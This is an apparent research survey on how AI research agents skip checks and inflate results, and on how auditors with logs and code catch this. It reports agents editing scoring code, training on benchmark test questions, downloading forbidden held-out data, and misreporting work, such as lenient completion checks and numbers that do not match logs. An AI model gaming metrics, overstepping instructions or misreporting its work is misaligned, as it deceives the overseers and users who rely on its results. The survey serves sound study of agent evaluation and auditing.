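| Greedy search with the researchers' new prompts | 15 points | More than 60% |
| Greedy search with AIDE's prompts | 16.6 points | More than 60% |

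So in many cases the agent had already produced a medal-winning version but submitted another one. Submitting the three versions with the best validation scores, and counting the best of them, recovered about 10 points. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because choosing by test score also favours versions that were lucky on the test set, and no method that selects without seeing the test scores could recover the whole difference.

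A gap like this can open without any bug or cheating. Suppose the true accuracies of an agent's versions have a standard deviation of τ, and validation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. If both are bell-shaped, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is half a percentage point and σ is one point, only 20% of the lead is real. The best of 50 versions would score about 2.5 points above the average version on validation but be only 0.5 points more accurate. With 500 versions, the most that Chan and colleagues allowed AIDE to produce, the validation lead would be 3.4 points and the true lead 0.7. The validation lead grows faster than the true one, which explains why the curves separate but not why the test results would fall. A fall could be chance, or it could come from versions with a bug that inflates their validation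 scores.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues list two causes of the gap: agents game the metrics they report, and they use the same validation set to search for solutions and to choose the final one. Agents can game these metrics because, in scaffolds like AIDE, the agent's own program calculates the validation score.

People overfit in this way too. Kaggle often lets competitors test several entries a day on a public leaderboard, and Chan and colleagues based their medals on the private leaderboard because some entries had overfitted to the public one. A long search doesn't always produce a large gap between validation scores and performance on new data, though. An agent that keeps querying one validation set could in principle tune its model to those examples, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) asks what keeps the gap small in ordinary machine learning research.

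### When the agent can edit the scoring code

MLE-bench keeps its grading program away from the agent, but in everyday engineering the scoring code is often in the same folder as the training code. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) recreated this situation in *RewardHackingAgents* with two open language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, and three tasks: judging credit risk, recognising images and classifying the sentiment of a text. They told the agents to improve the metric and did not suggest changing how it was calculated.

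In about half of the runs, the agents edited the scoring code or how it reported its result. Where those edits could take effect, the reported scores were substantially higher than the true ones. When the researchers calculated the score from a clean copy outside the agents' workspace, no edit affected it. This protection made the median run 25% to 31% longer. No agent tried to read the test data during training.

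Agents edited the scoring code in about half of the runs with each language model, but this rate may hide a difference between the two agent designs. Each design supplied half of the runs, so one may have edited the code almost every time and the other almost never. The study also tested only two models, neither close to the current best, so it is better evidence that the protection works than of how often today's agents would need it.

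Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control that changed nothing. The reported score still differed from the reference in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. They therefore count a mismatch as tampering only if the files show an edit or forbidden access.

### Training on the test in PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom. Each agent gets a base model, which has learned from a large body of text but not yet from examples of good answers. The agent has ten hours on one H100 processor, with internet access, to raise the model's score on one named test. The benchmark uses four base models and seven tests, which cover areas including mathematics, coding and health advice. The agent finds its own training data but may not train on the test questions or substitute another model. A language model then audits the run's code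 and data, and a run that broke either rule receives the base model's score.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 23.2%, about three times the base models' 7.5%. Versions of those models that their developers had trained to follow instructions averaged 51.1%. But base models often fail because they give their answers in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without the usual chat formatting, the base models averaged 18.1%. The best agent beat that baseline by only 5.1 points, compared with 15.7 over the original score, and most of the other agents scored at or below the new baseline.

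The audit produced 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none, and its average score of 21.6% was almost the same as Opus's. Each agent's score varied by one or two points from run to run, so an evaluator could hardly have told the two apart by score, though they behaved very differently. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules, but Gemini's lack of flags at almost the same score is evidence against a simple link.

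Some of the contamination looks like the result of a missing check. The public data for BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, includes a part labeled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on this part without detecting the problem. Comparing it with the test questions would have exposed the overlap in minutes. Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that includes problems derived from the coding test HumanEval, and that kind of contamination is harder to spot.

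Other agents knowingly trained on benchmark questions. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was "to overfit to GPQA".

An agent that checks its training data for test material may score lower than one that doesn't. While preparing a model for HumanEval, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that removed training examples containing any of more than 70 function names from the test. Its model reached 37.3%. The filter can't have raised that score and may have lowered it by removing useful examples. The audit makes such care worthwhile, but Rank and colleagues note that their auditor can miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules.

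Scores have risen since the original study. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved results by adding structure to the agent's work, such as explicit steps for planning, data preparation and evaluation.

### How much of a gain survives an audit

In the CIFAR speedrun, an image-recognition contest, competitors train a network to 94% accuracy on small images in as little time as possible. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had five runs each. Fable improved on the best existing recipe by 22.0%, according to the timer that the agents worked with.

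Evaluators then removed the changes that had affected the measurement without making training more efficient, and timed the best solution over 200 runs. It set a new record of 1.828 seconds, 7.6% less than the old record of 1.978. About a third of the gain remained, though the comparison is rough because the agents' timer and the final one worked differently. Fable had trained on smaller images first and full-sized ones later, a method already used in other image contests but new to this one.

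Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record recipe, so the evaluators started them from an older, slower one. The two models improved on that by 22.9% and 23.4%, but most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule, which the evaluators had lengthened so that the starting recipe would reliably reach 94%. The three models look equally good by percentage alone, because the percentage doesn't show where the gains came from.

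In its own notes, Fable separated its "genuine" speedups from the others, so it had the information to report them honestly. It often pursued the others after it had declared the work complete and the scaffold had told it to keep improving.

### A checkable score for alignment research

Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision, in which Claude-based agents did alignment research, also depended on a score that software could calculate:

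share of the gap closed = (result − weak model) / (strong model − weak model)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 80% of the time when trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 79.4% using only the weak supervisor's labels has closed 97% of the gap, the same share the agents closed.

Calculating this score requires the correct answers, but the research is meant to help supervise models on problems where nobody has them. The agents also spent hundreds of hours searching for methods that scored well on this measure, so the methods may depend on the particular models and data used. That could explain why the methods did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

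### What a hidden test set does catch

Benchmarks of this kind are valuable because anyone can run them again with another model, and every agent faces the same data and metric. Toledo and colleagues could measure the validation-test gap only because MLE-bench had a test set that the agents couldn't see. Asking experts to grade open-ended research covers more of the work, but it is slower and harder to repeat.

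Automatic scoring also makes the benchmark itself easy to test. Chan and colleagues worried that descriptions of famous competitions might lead models to reproduce memorised winning methods. They rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise where the tasks came from, and GPT-4o's medal rate went from 8.5% to 8.4%. This doesn't rule out memorisation in newer models, but anyone can repeat the experiment with them.

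Leakage can also lower an agent's score on a hidden test set. Suppose an agent has two versions of the X-ray model. The first is right on 90% of the images in both the validation and test sets. The second trained on copies of some validation images, so it scores 96% on validation but 87% on the test. The agent submits the second because its validation score is higher, and loses three points on the test. Over many tasks, an agent that keeps its validation set free of leakage should win more medals.

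A leak lowers the agent's benchmark score only if it changes which version the agent submits. If the same copies inflate every version's validation score by six points, the best version still ranks first and the benchmark score doesn't fall. Only the agent's estimate of its accuracy is wrong, and MLE-bench doesn't require that estimate. Comparing each agent's validation score with its test score would expose the error and take little extra work.

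Even that comparison fails when the test set has the same leak, as it would in a competition made from finished hospital records. This may be why the data science solutions with leakage tended to score higher.

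## Why do agents skip checks they can describe?

An agent might skip a check because it never learned to make it, or it might know the check and still not make it or act on the result. Better training material could fix the first problem but might do little for the second. One way to find out what a model knows is to give it someone else's flawed study and ask what is wrong with it.

### Finding the leak in someone else's paper

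Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a 2021 paper about a rescue drone that recognises gestures. Six members of a laboratory had performed ten gestures, and software reduced each video frame to the positions of 18 joints. The 2021 paper reported that a network trained on 90% of the data and tested on the other 10% reached 99.5% accuracy in training and 99.1% on the test.

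That split almost certainly put the same people in both sets, because holding out even one of the six would have taken about 17% of the data if all contributed equally. The network could therefore have learned each person's proportions and habits, so the test didn't measure how well it would work on a stranger. Varga inferred this leak from the published description and did not rerun the experiment.

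All six models reached the same conclusion from how the data was split, training and test curves that almost coincided, and an error table with hardly any errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 also found 99% suspicious because systems tested on new people usually reach 70% to 90%.

The prompt helped the models a good deal. In it, Varga asked whether the procedure was free from data leakage and told them to examine the split, the curves and the table of errors. Only GLM-5 mentioned the paper's other fault, which was keeping the version of the network with the highest test accuracy. The prompt didn't point to that fault, although it did include a request for any other flaws. Varga tested the models on only one paper, with no sound paper for comparison, so they might have reported leakage in a clean study too.

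Even so, the result suggests that ignorance doesn't explain every skipped check. DeepSeek-V3 found the leak in the drone paper, but in LeakBench a DeepSeek V3 agent used hospital data recorded after admission in nine of ten runs, even though the prompt told it to predict at admission. The two leaks differ in kind, and spotting a fault in a finished paper may be easier than avoiding one while building a model.

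### Warnings that agents answered with caveats

The two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* are the clearest example of agents ignoring their own checks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of a good unpublished paper that it couldn't see, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission.

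One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to build an alarm that warns when TabPFN, a model for tables of data, becomes less accurate on new cases. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, money for processors and full internet access.

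The authors graded the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found.

| Paper | The human expert's criticism | The agent's own final review |
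|---|---|---|
| Personality | The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personality | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic, not how wordy the answer is |
| Personality | Dense writing with too many hedges | A 40-line block of hedges argues with imaginary reviewers |
| TabPFN | A few failed attempts don't show that no method can work | Failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that there is no advantage |
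| TabPFN | Little that earlier work had not done | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which probably contributed to the hedged writing that both reviewers criticised. They kept the datasets and the basic approach. They ignored these checks but did report them, since a patient reader could find the warnings in the caveats.

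Lack of time or money doesn't explain this response. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its ideas within the first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

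Kirgis and colleagues think the agents failed to set priorities. The reviews listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. The agents also relied too heavily on the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

The agents did act on some warnings about individual experiments. After one bad review, the personality agent ran stronger tests, and a comparison with a rival method overturned its main claim. When a new result seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The warnings they failed to act on concerned the design of the whole project, and responding properly would have meant discarding days of work.

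The study has limits that affect this reading. Its instructions required the agents to write a paper and gave them no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to turn its failed attempts into a negative claim. Because the automatic reviewer rejected every draft, nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one. The human graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in another scaffold used more realistic data but had many of the same faults.

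### Where agents corrected themselves

Agents behaved more encouragingly in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, which Torres (2026) dates to 19 November in *No. 036*. In that study, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. Maier counts 32 such corrections in a summary that is also the source for the figures that follow.

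The checks were most reliable when an agent ran code or compared it directly with a claim. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. When auditing agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

One laboratory's agents also founded a journal. When its reviewers ran out of credits and stopped working, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

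The editor posted a warning, and less than two minutes later another agent audited its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent evidently knew how to look for leaked answers but did so only after the warning.

Reviewers that read only the text were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those described the limitation. If half of all drafts are broken, such an objection raises the chance that a draft is broken from 50% to only 52% (11/21). A corrected version of the drone paper could have revealed this problem, but Varga's experiment didn't include one.

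A guest editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. The major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones in 24 of 120. The criticisms therefore had some value, but the editor had to test them to find out which ones mattered.

The setting also reduced the penalty for honest reporting. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work, but according to Maier that advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones. The self-corrections also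 came from the first laboratory, so they show what agents do in a laboratory designed for checking results and may be rarer elsewhere.

The agents were worse at judging what a correct number meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% cited this as proof that there was none. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on server requests and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

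### Training that rewards scores

Training that rewards a high validation score can teach an agent not to look for leaks. Suppose one X-ray pipeline in ten has a leak that raises the validation score from 90% to 96% but lowers the score on a clean test from 90% to 87%. If the reward is the validation score, an agent that finds and removes every leak earns 0.6 points less on average than one that never looks. It would earn 0.3 points more if the reward were the clean test score.

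Rewards based on people's approval could have a similar effect. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe giving four research projects to a team of agents at Lossfunk. Three of the projects failed, and the agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures. The agents also tested a hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95% below established results. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training on human feedback rewards agreeable, optimistic answers.

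They didn't test that suspicion, and their account contains a simpler cause for part of the problem. The agents that judged the experiments relied on the coding agent's reports and didn't examine the raw logs. A judge that reads only an optimistic summary may repeat the summary's mistakes even if it isn't sycophantic. The models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, are also old.

Agents can check carefully when a mistake would hold back their score. *Organon* (2026) describes agents that search for better programs and revise their own search methods. In every run, the agent corrected at least one of its own tools or revisions. In one task, an automatic test was supposed to flag new versions that did worse than their predecessors, but it counted every legal output as a success, so it never flagged any. After the agent repaired the test, it flagged a version that had lost twelve successes.

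A broken test makes the search worse, which is enough to explain those repairs without assuming that agents have a general concern for accuracy. Incentives could also explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reran experiments to get lucky scores in InnovationEval but behaved well in the nanoGPT speedrun, where luck wasn't rewarded. This is evidence that agents respond to the rewards of their current task, but it is weaker evidence that training rewards caused the habit, since a model could work out the incentives from its instructions.

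### A literature without failed checks

Models also learn from published research, which contains far more successes than failures. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan estimates the under-representation of null results (studies that found no effect) at about 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology. Chauhan argues that an AI system that automatically retrieves papers, generates hypotheses and evaluates them could amplify this distortion by a factor of 2.18. If the three stages contributed equally, each would increase it by about 30%.

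These are rough estimates, not measurements of an agent at work. They also concern results, and a paper can omit a tacit check whether its result was positive or negative. Trehan and Chopra make the more relevant point that models have few records of failed attempts to learn from. The thousands of finished papers an agent was trained on may include few accounts of a researcher finding a leak and starting again.

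Many agents report negative results, which they would rarely do if publication bias had simply taught them to report success. According to Maier, only 22.6% of the 936 studies supported their main hypothesis. Both agents in the shadow evaluations also dropped positive claims. The literature may instead influence how agents write about failure. The TabPFN agent claimed a general impossibility after a few methods failed, much like the 68% of null abstracts that claimed to prove there was no effect. Human researchers make this mistake too, so the agents may have learned it from them.

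### Losing track over a long run

A language model's context, the text it can consider at once, is limited. During a long project, the scaffold shortens or removes older text, and an instruction to check something may disappear with it. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents acknowledge rules about exploration time early in a run and break them later. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent had one paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool, and one agent never used it.

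Trehan and Chopra saw similar lapses. Their coding agent made up training settings instead of looking them up in the plan, which left it unclear what conditions an experiment had run under. In the same way, an agent could easily miss a check that depends on remembering an earlier decision, such as whether the test set is still untouched.

A software bug in the shadow evaluations provided a rough test of this explanation. It forced the scaffold to restart the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN project and five times in the personality project, and the agent lost context each time. Yet the two runs failed in the same ways and produced papers of similar quality. Because there were only two runs, on different questions, the comparison can't rule out a moderate effect from losing context.

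Forgetting also probably doesn't explain why agents ignore checks. The agents received new reviews with each round of revision and answered them, so they could see the warnings when they decided to add caveats. The agent in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* called its energy finding uninterpretable in its own review and still left the claim in the abstract.

### Instructions that never ask

Agents follow instructions, and those instructions often leave out what a colleague would do without being told. LeakBench provides the best evidence for this explanation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra used leaking hospital columns in all ten runs when told only to maximise the score, and in none when the prompt also said that the prediction had to be made at admission.

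Asking for an audit can work too. In one run of *Infinity Machine*, which cost $9.86 in total, an agent looked for an open problem whose best known result it could beat. It chose one with a record of 215, but a separate auditing step found on public leaderboards that other agents had already reached 223. Without the audit, the system would have rediscovered a published solution and announced it as new.

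Other agents broke rules that their instructions spelled out. In *Into the Unknown*, the task description required, among other things, that every number in the paper match an entry in the logs. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted each one up to five times so that it could review its work and continue. Even so, the 135 submissions contained 114 integrity failures. The researchers name lenient self-verification as one of the agents' recurring weaknesses.

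The difference may come from what the instructions contained. The hospital prompt included a fact that settled which columns the agent could use. The research rules required the agent to compare a long paper with its logs many times and correct any mismatches, and a single lapse was enough to fail. Asking for a check therefore seems to help most when the agent would otherwise omit it, and less when the agent must also judge the result and give something up because of it.

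### Will better models remove the problem?

The same benchmark also provides the best evidence that skipped checks are a temporary weakness. GPT-6 Astra met every integrity requirement on 11 of the 15 problems, compared with six for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents did so on none. With only 15 problems each, luck could explain part of the gap between Astra and Sol, but it can't fully explain the gap between Astra and the six agents at zero. GPT-6 Astra was also the automatic judge, and it might favour its own work.

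*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reaches a similar conclusion with older models. Across more than 25,000 runs, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%. The researchers compared only two simple scaffolds, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about the effect of a scaffold that forces an agent to act on a failed check.

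They also gave agents the first steps of earlier successful runs. This was enough on routine tasks, but on tasks that required testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when they received almost the entire solution, which a missing reminder can't explain. Difficulty doesn't explain everything either, because agents ignored evidence more often on routine workflows (82% of traces) than on the hypothesis tasks (60%). Some of the evidence ignored in routine work may not have mattered, though.

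Higher scores on ordinary benchmarks would not prove that agents had learned to check. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Claude agents answered 95% of questions about single-cell biology correctly, and 83% when they were given no data. Their accuracy was 41% when a correct answer counted only if the agent also responded to missing evidence and followed the evidence when it was reversed. A later model could score above 95% on the original questions by knowing more biology, yet still score 41% on the stricter measure.

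An agent can also ignore a warning because it lacks the ability to act on it. The TabPFN agent may have kept its weak design because it couldn't think of a better one, in which case adding caveats was the most honest response. Kirgis and colleagues describe the failure as a lack of creative problem solving, but some of the co-authors think the agents were stuck on their first idea. Lack of ability is a weaker explanation for the energy agent, which had an easy way to test its suspicion.

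On current evidence, missing instructions best explain why capable agents skip checks in short tasks, and task rewards best explain why agents deliberately inflate their results. Neither explains well why some agents ask for criticism, receive it and still keep their conclusion. Limited ability is probably part of the reason, but it is hard to distinguish from a learned preference for finishing the task.

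### Experiments that would separate the causes

Researchers could test each explanation's prediction in a controlled experiment by planting a known fault, such as duplicated patients, in an otherwise ordinary project.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards scores | Train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one rewarded for its validation score and one for its score on a hidden clean test | The second copy looks for the fault more often in new tasks |
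| The literature lacks failed checks | Train one copy on laboratory notebooks and debugging records, and another on the same amount of published papers | The copy trained on notebooks makes more checks unasked |
| Agents lose context | Plant the fault early in some runs and late in others, and repeat the original instructions just before it in half of them | Agents miss more late faults, and the repetition removes the difference |
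| Nobody asks | Add one sentence asking the agent to look for faults in the data | Agents find and repair the fault at a much higher rate |
| Models lack ability | Tell the agent exactly what the fault is and require a repair | Agents still fail, and stronger models succeed |

The last experiment also helps interpret the others. If an agent can repair a fault when required to, but leaves the same fault alone after finding it by itself, lack of ability can't be why it left the fault alone.

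These comparisons need more runs than most studies of agents have made. Suppose agents look for the fault in 20% of runs under one condition and 50% under another. An experimenter would need about 39 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At $3,000 in model credits per run, the budget in the shadow evaluations, the comparison could cost $234,000. Hour-long tasks would cost far less, but experimenters couldn't use them to study what an agent forgets over six days.

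## Can a reviewer tell from the finished report?

A person may still catch an agent's mistake when the work comes back, whatever made the agent skip the check. A supervisor who meets a student every week gets many earlier chances. The student shows a plot with an odd bump, mentions a run that crashed twice or hesitates before giving a number, and the supervisor asks about it. An agent that delivers the whole project at once gives the supervisor none of these chances. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, add that a final report doesn't show which negative results changed the direction of the research, or whether a later claim rests on an earlier error.

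They found such an error in their own system, an AI research agent that keeps detailed records. During a study of immune cells, the agent had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" became one family. That round's conclusion depended on these groups. A biologist who saw the list would probably have objected at once, but the mistake was discovered only in an audit after the run.

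### How much the files add

Luo and colleagues measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing an agent's logs and code. For each of the four faults they had looked for in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, they assembled 200 of those systems' projects, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each project had the fault, using either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code. In both cases, its instructions described what to look for.

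| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

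From the papers alone, the auditor's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Access to the logs and code improved detection of every type of fault, most of all leakage.

The leakage result partly reflects how the researchers made the test cases. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the original projects, so the researchers inserted these faults by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, nobody could have found the leak by reading them, so accuracy was bound to be near 50%. For the other two faults, the files raised accuracy by only 15 to 17 points. That smaller gain may be a better guide to faults that agents produce themselves.

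A reviewer can find a leak from the paper alone if it describes the faulty method accurately. The models that found the leak in the drone paper had only its text, which explained how the data was split. If an agent writes that it kept the test set separate but its code did not, a reviewer needs the code to find the leak.

Agents' papers can also look better than the work behind them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers. An automatic reviewer given only the manuscripts scored them on the ten-point scale used by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Papers by Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to the conference scored by the same reviewer. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs. The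 average score fell for each agent's papers, by 0.85 points for Claude Code's and 0.42 for Codex's.

The two kinds of review used different software and instructions, so stricter reviewers could explain part of the drop, but they can't easily explain why the ranking of topics reversed. Kimi Code's papers on topics that need graphics processors scored 0.20 points higher than its other papers when reviewers saw only the manuscript, and 0.50 points lower when reviewers could open the files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in these well-established fields but have more trouble running the experiments correctly.

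The manuscript-only reviewer was also a weak judge of human work. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while the conference's human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. Part of the human reviewers' gap is expected, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. Still, an expert reader might see more in an agent's manuscript than this reviewer did.

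### What the files reveal

Zhang and colleagues also inspected the papers and files themselves. The table gives the share of each agent's 39 papers with each problem.

| Problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% | Only in the files |
| Planned experiments or baselines are missing from the work | 21% | 18% | 33% | Mostly in the files |
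| Too few datasets, models or seeds | 41% | 26% | 82% | Often in the paper |
| False or faulty references | 8% | 36% | 72% | In a literature search |

An attentive reader could catch a test on only one small dataset or a faulty reference without the agent's files, because papers usually disclose the former and anyone can look up the latter. The same reader could miss an invented result or a baseline that the agent never ran, because the paper can still be internally consistent. Codex had the fewest mismatches, but many of its papers were small pilot studies, so honest reporting did not guarantee strong evidence.

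*Into the Unknown* extended this kind of inspection to newer agents and to fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, producing 135 papers. For each follow-up, Claude Opus 5 drafted a list of defects that would make an agent's paper untrustworthy regardless of its findings, and the scientists edited the list. These defects included reported numbers that did not come from the logs and code that did not use the method described in the paper.

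GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times with access to the paper, code and logs. A submission passed an item if at least three of the four judgments agreed that it did, and a single failed item meant that the whole submission failed. By this standard, 114 of the 135 had integrity defects, and many had several:

- In 90 submissions, the paper and the code didn't match.
- In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.
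- In 68, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done.
- In 23, the agent used held-out data during development.
- In 21, comparisons or conclusions were misleading.
- In 15, the agent misreported the results of a baseline.
- In two, the agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed.

The 21 that passed all came from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) never passed, even when the researchers required only 90% of the items, so the strict rule doesn't explain their failures. The 90% rule raised Opus 5.5 from four papers to nine.

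Many of the defects would not be visible in the finished report. *Beyond fabrication*, an independent analysis of the same submissions, gives examples from the judge's notes. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the data) when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. In both cases, the reported and actual numbers are plausible.

The same is true of most unsupported results. Two annotators traced numbers from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 were real values that belonged to something else. In one paper, the accuracy credited to the new method was the baseline's. In another, the 1.57 reported for the extra operations a quantum program needed appeared only in a log, as the number of seconds a step had taken. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers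 estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are of this kind. A reviewer who only searches the files for a reported number will usually find it and may wrongly conclude that the claim is sound.

An agent's own assurance can mislead a reader too. In one *Into the Unknown* project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The completion check took its list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned experiments had never started. The researchers found lenient checks in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected.

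The failed runs that might have prompted a supervisor to ask questions were often missing from the files as well. Agents had to submit certain records with the paper, such as a plan dated before the evaluation, a training log for each seed or a list of what they had tried. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate.

### When the auditor is wrong

A reviewer who has the logs and code is still unreliable. At the false alarm rates that Luo and colleagues measured, checking a sound project for all four faults would produce at least one false alarm about 77% of the time, if the errors are independent. When a fault is rare, a larger share of the alarms are false. Suppose 10 of 100 projects have leaked data. The auditor with logs and code would flag about eight of them and 20 of the 90 sound ones. A person who read only the flagged projects would have 28 to check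 instead of 100, but would miss about two leaks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old, small model, and newer auditors are probably better, but they still disagree with each other. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 rejudge 30 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions with the same instructions GPT-6 Astra had used. Opus passed 12 on integrity and Astra had passed six, and they agreed on 22 of the 30. Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though that difference could be chance. Nobody settled the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. The count of 114 defective papers therefore depends on the judge, although both judges found OpenAI's agents the cleanest and the open-weight ones the worst.

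*Into the Unknown* compared its judge with scientists who read papers by three of the agents. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' verdicts on whether a paper had met its goal, and with their view on 83% of the major weaknesses that the checklists covered. But the scientists were assessing the papers' scientific merit, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether the judge was right that a number didn't match a log.

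### Records that an auditor can search

Logs are more useful when an auditor can find the relevant part. DiscoveryAgent saves a checkpoint after every step, with the agent's messages, results and code, and writes a readable summary. To test whether this helps, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on a star classification task and altered 25 to make the results look better, repeating this with five different selections. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the false claims. The researchers ran the same test on two other systems, Kosmos and a coding agent that ran in a loop.

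With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor's average F1 score was 0.965, about what it would get by finding 24 of the 25 false claims with one false alarm. With the report alone, the average was 0.268, about what it would get, for example, by finding four with one false alarm. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67, so the auditor evidently missed most of the false claims. Auditors did worse with the other systems' records than with DiscoveryAgent's.

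The misses on those systems show why access alone isn't enough. The researchers removed a warning from one report on the coding agent's work, which had said that the agent used the same validation set to choose its model and to evaluate it at the end. All three auditors missed this artificial example of an unreported check, even though they had the full record. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments. In Kosmos's files, the correct value for one inflated figure was in a second document that the main summary only pointed to, and three of six auditors found it.

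The test measures whether a report matches its record. If an agent leaks test data and accurately reports the inflated score, the two match and the test misses the leak. An auditor therefore also has to question the procedure. One of Queen and colleagues' auditors did this in a real case. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to. The auditor traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round when it happened. The researchers restored the project to the end of the previous round, blocked the source and reran the rest.

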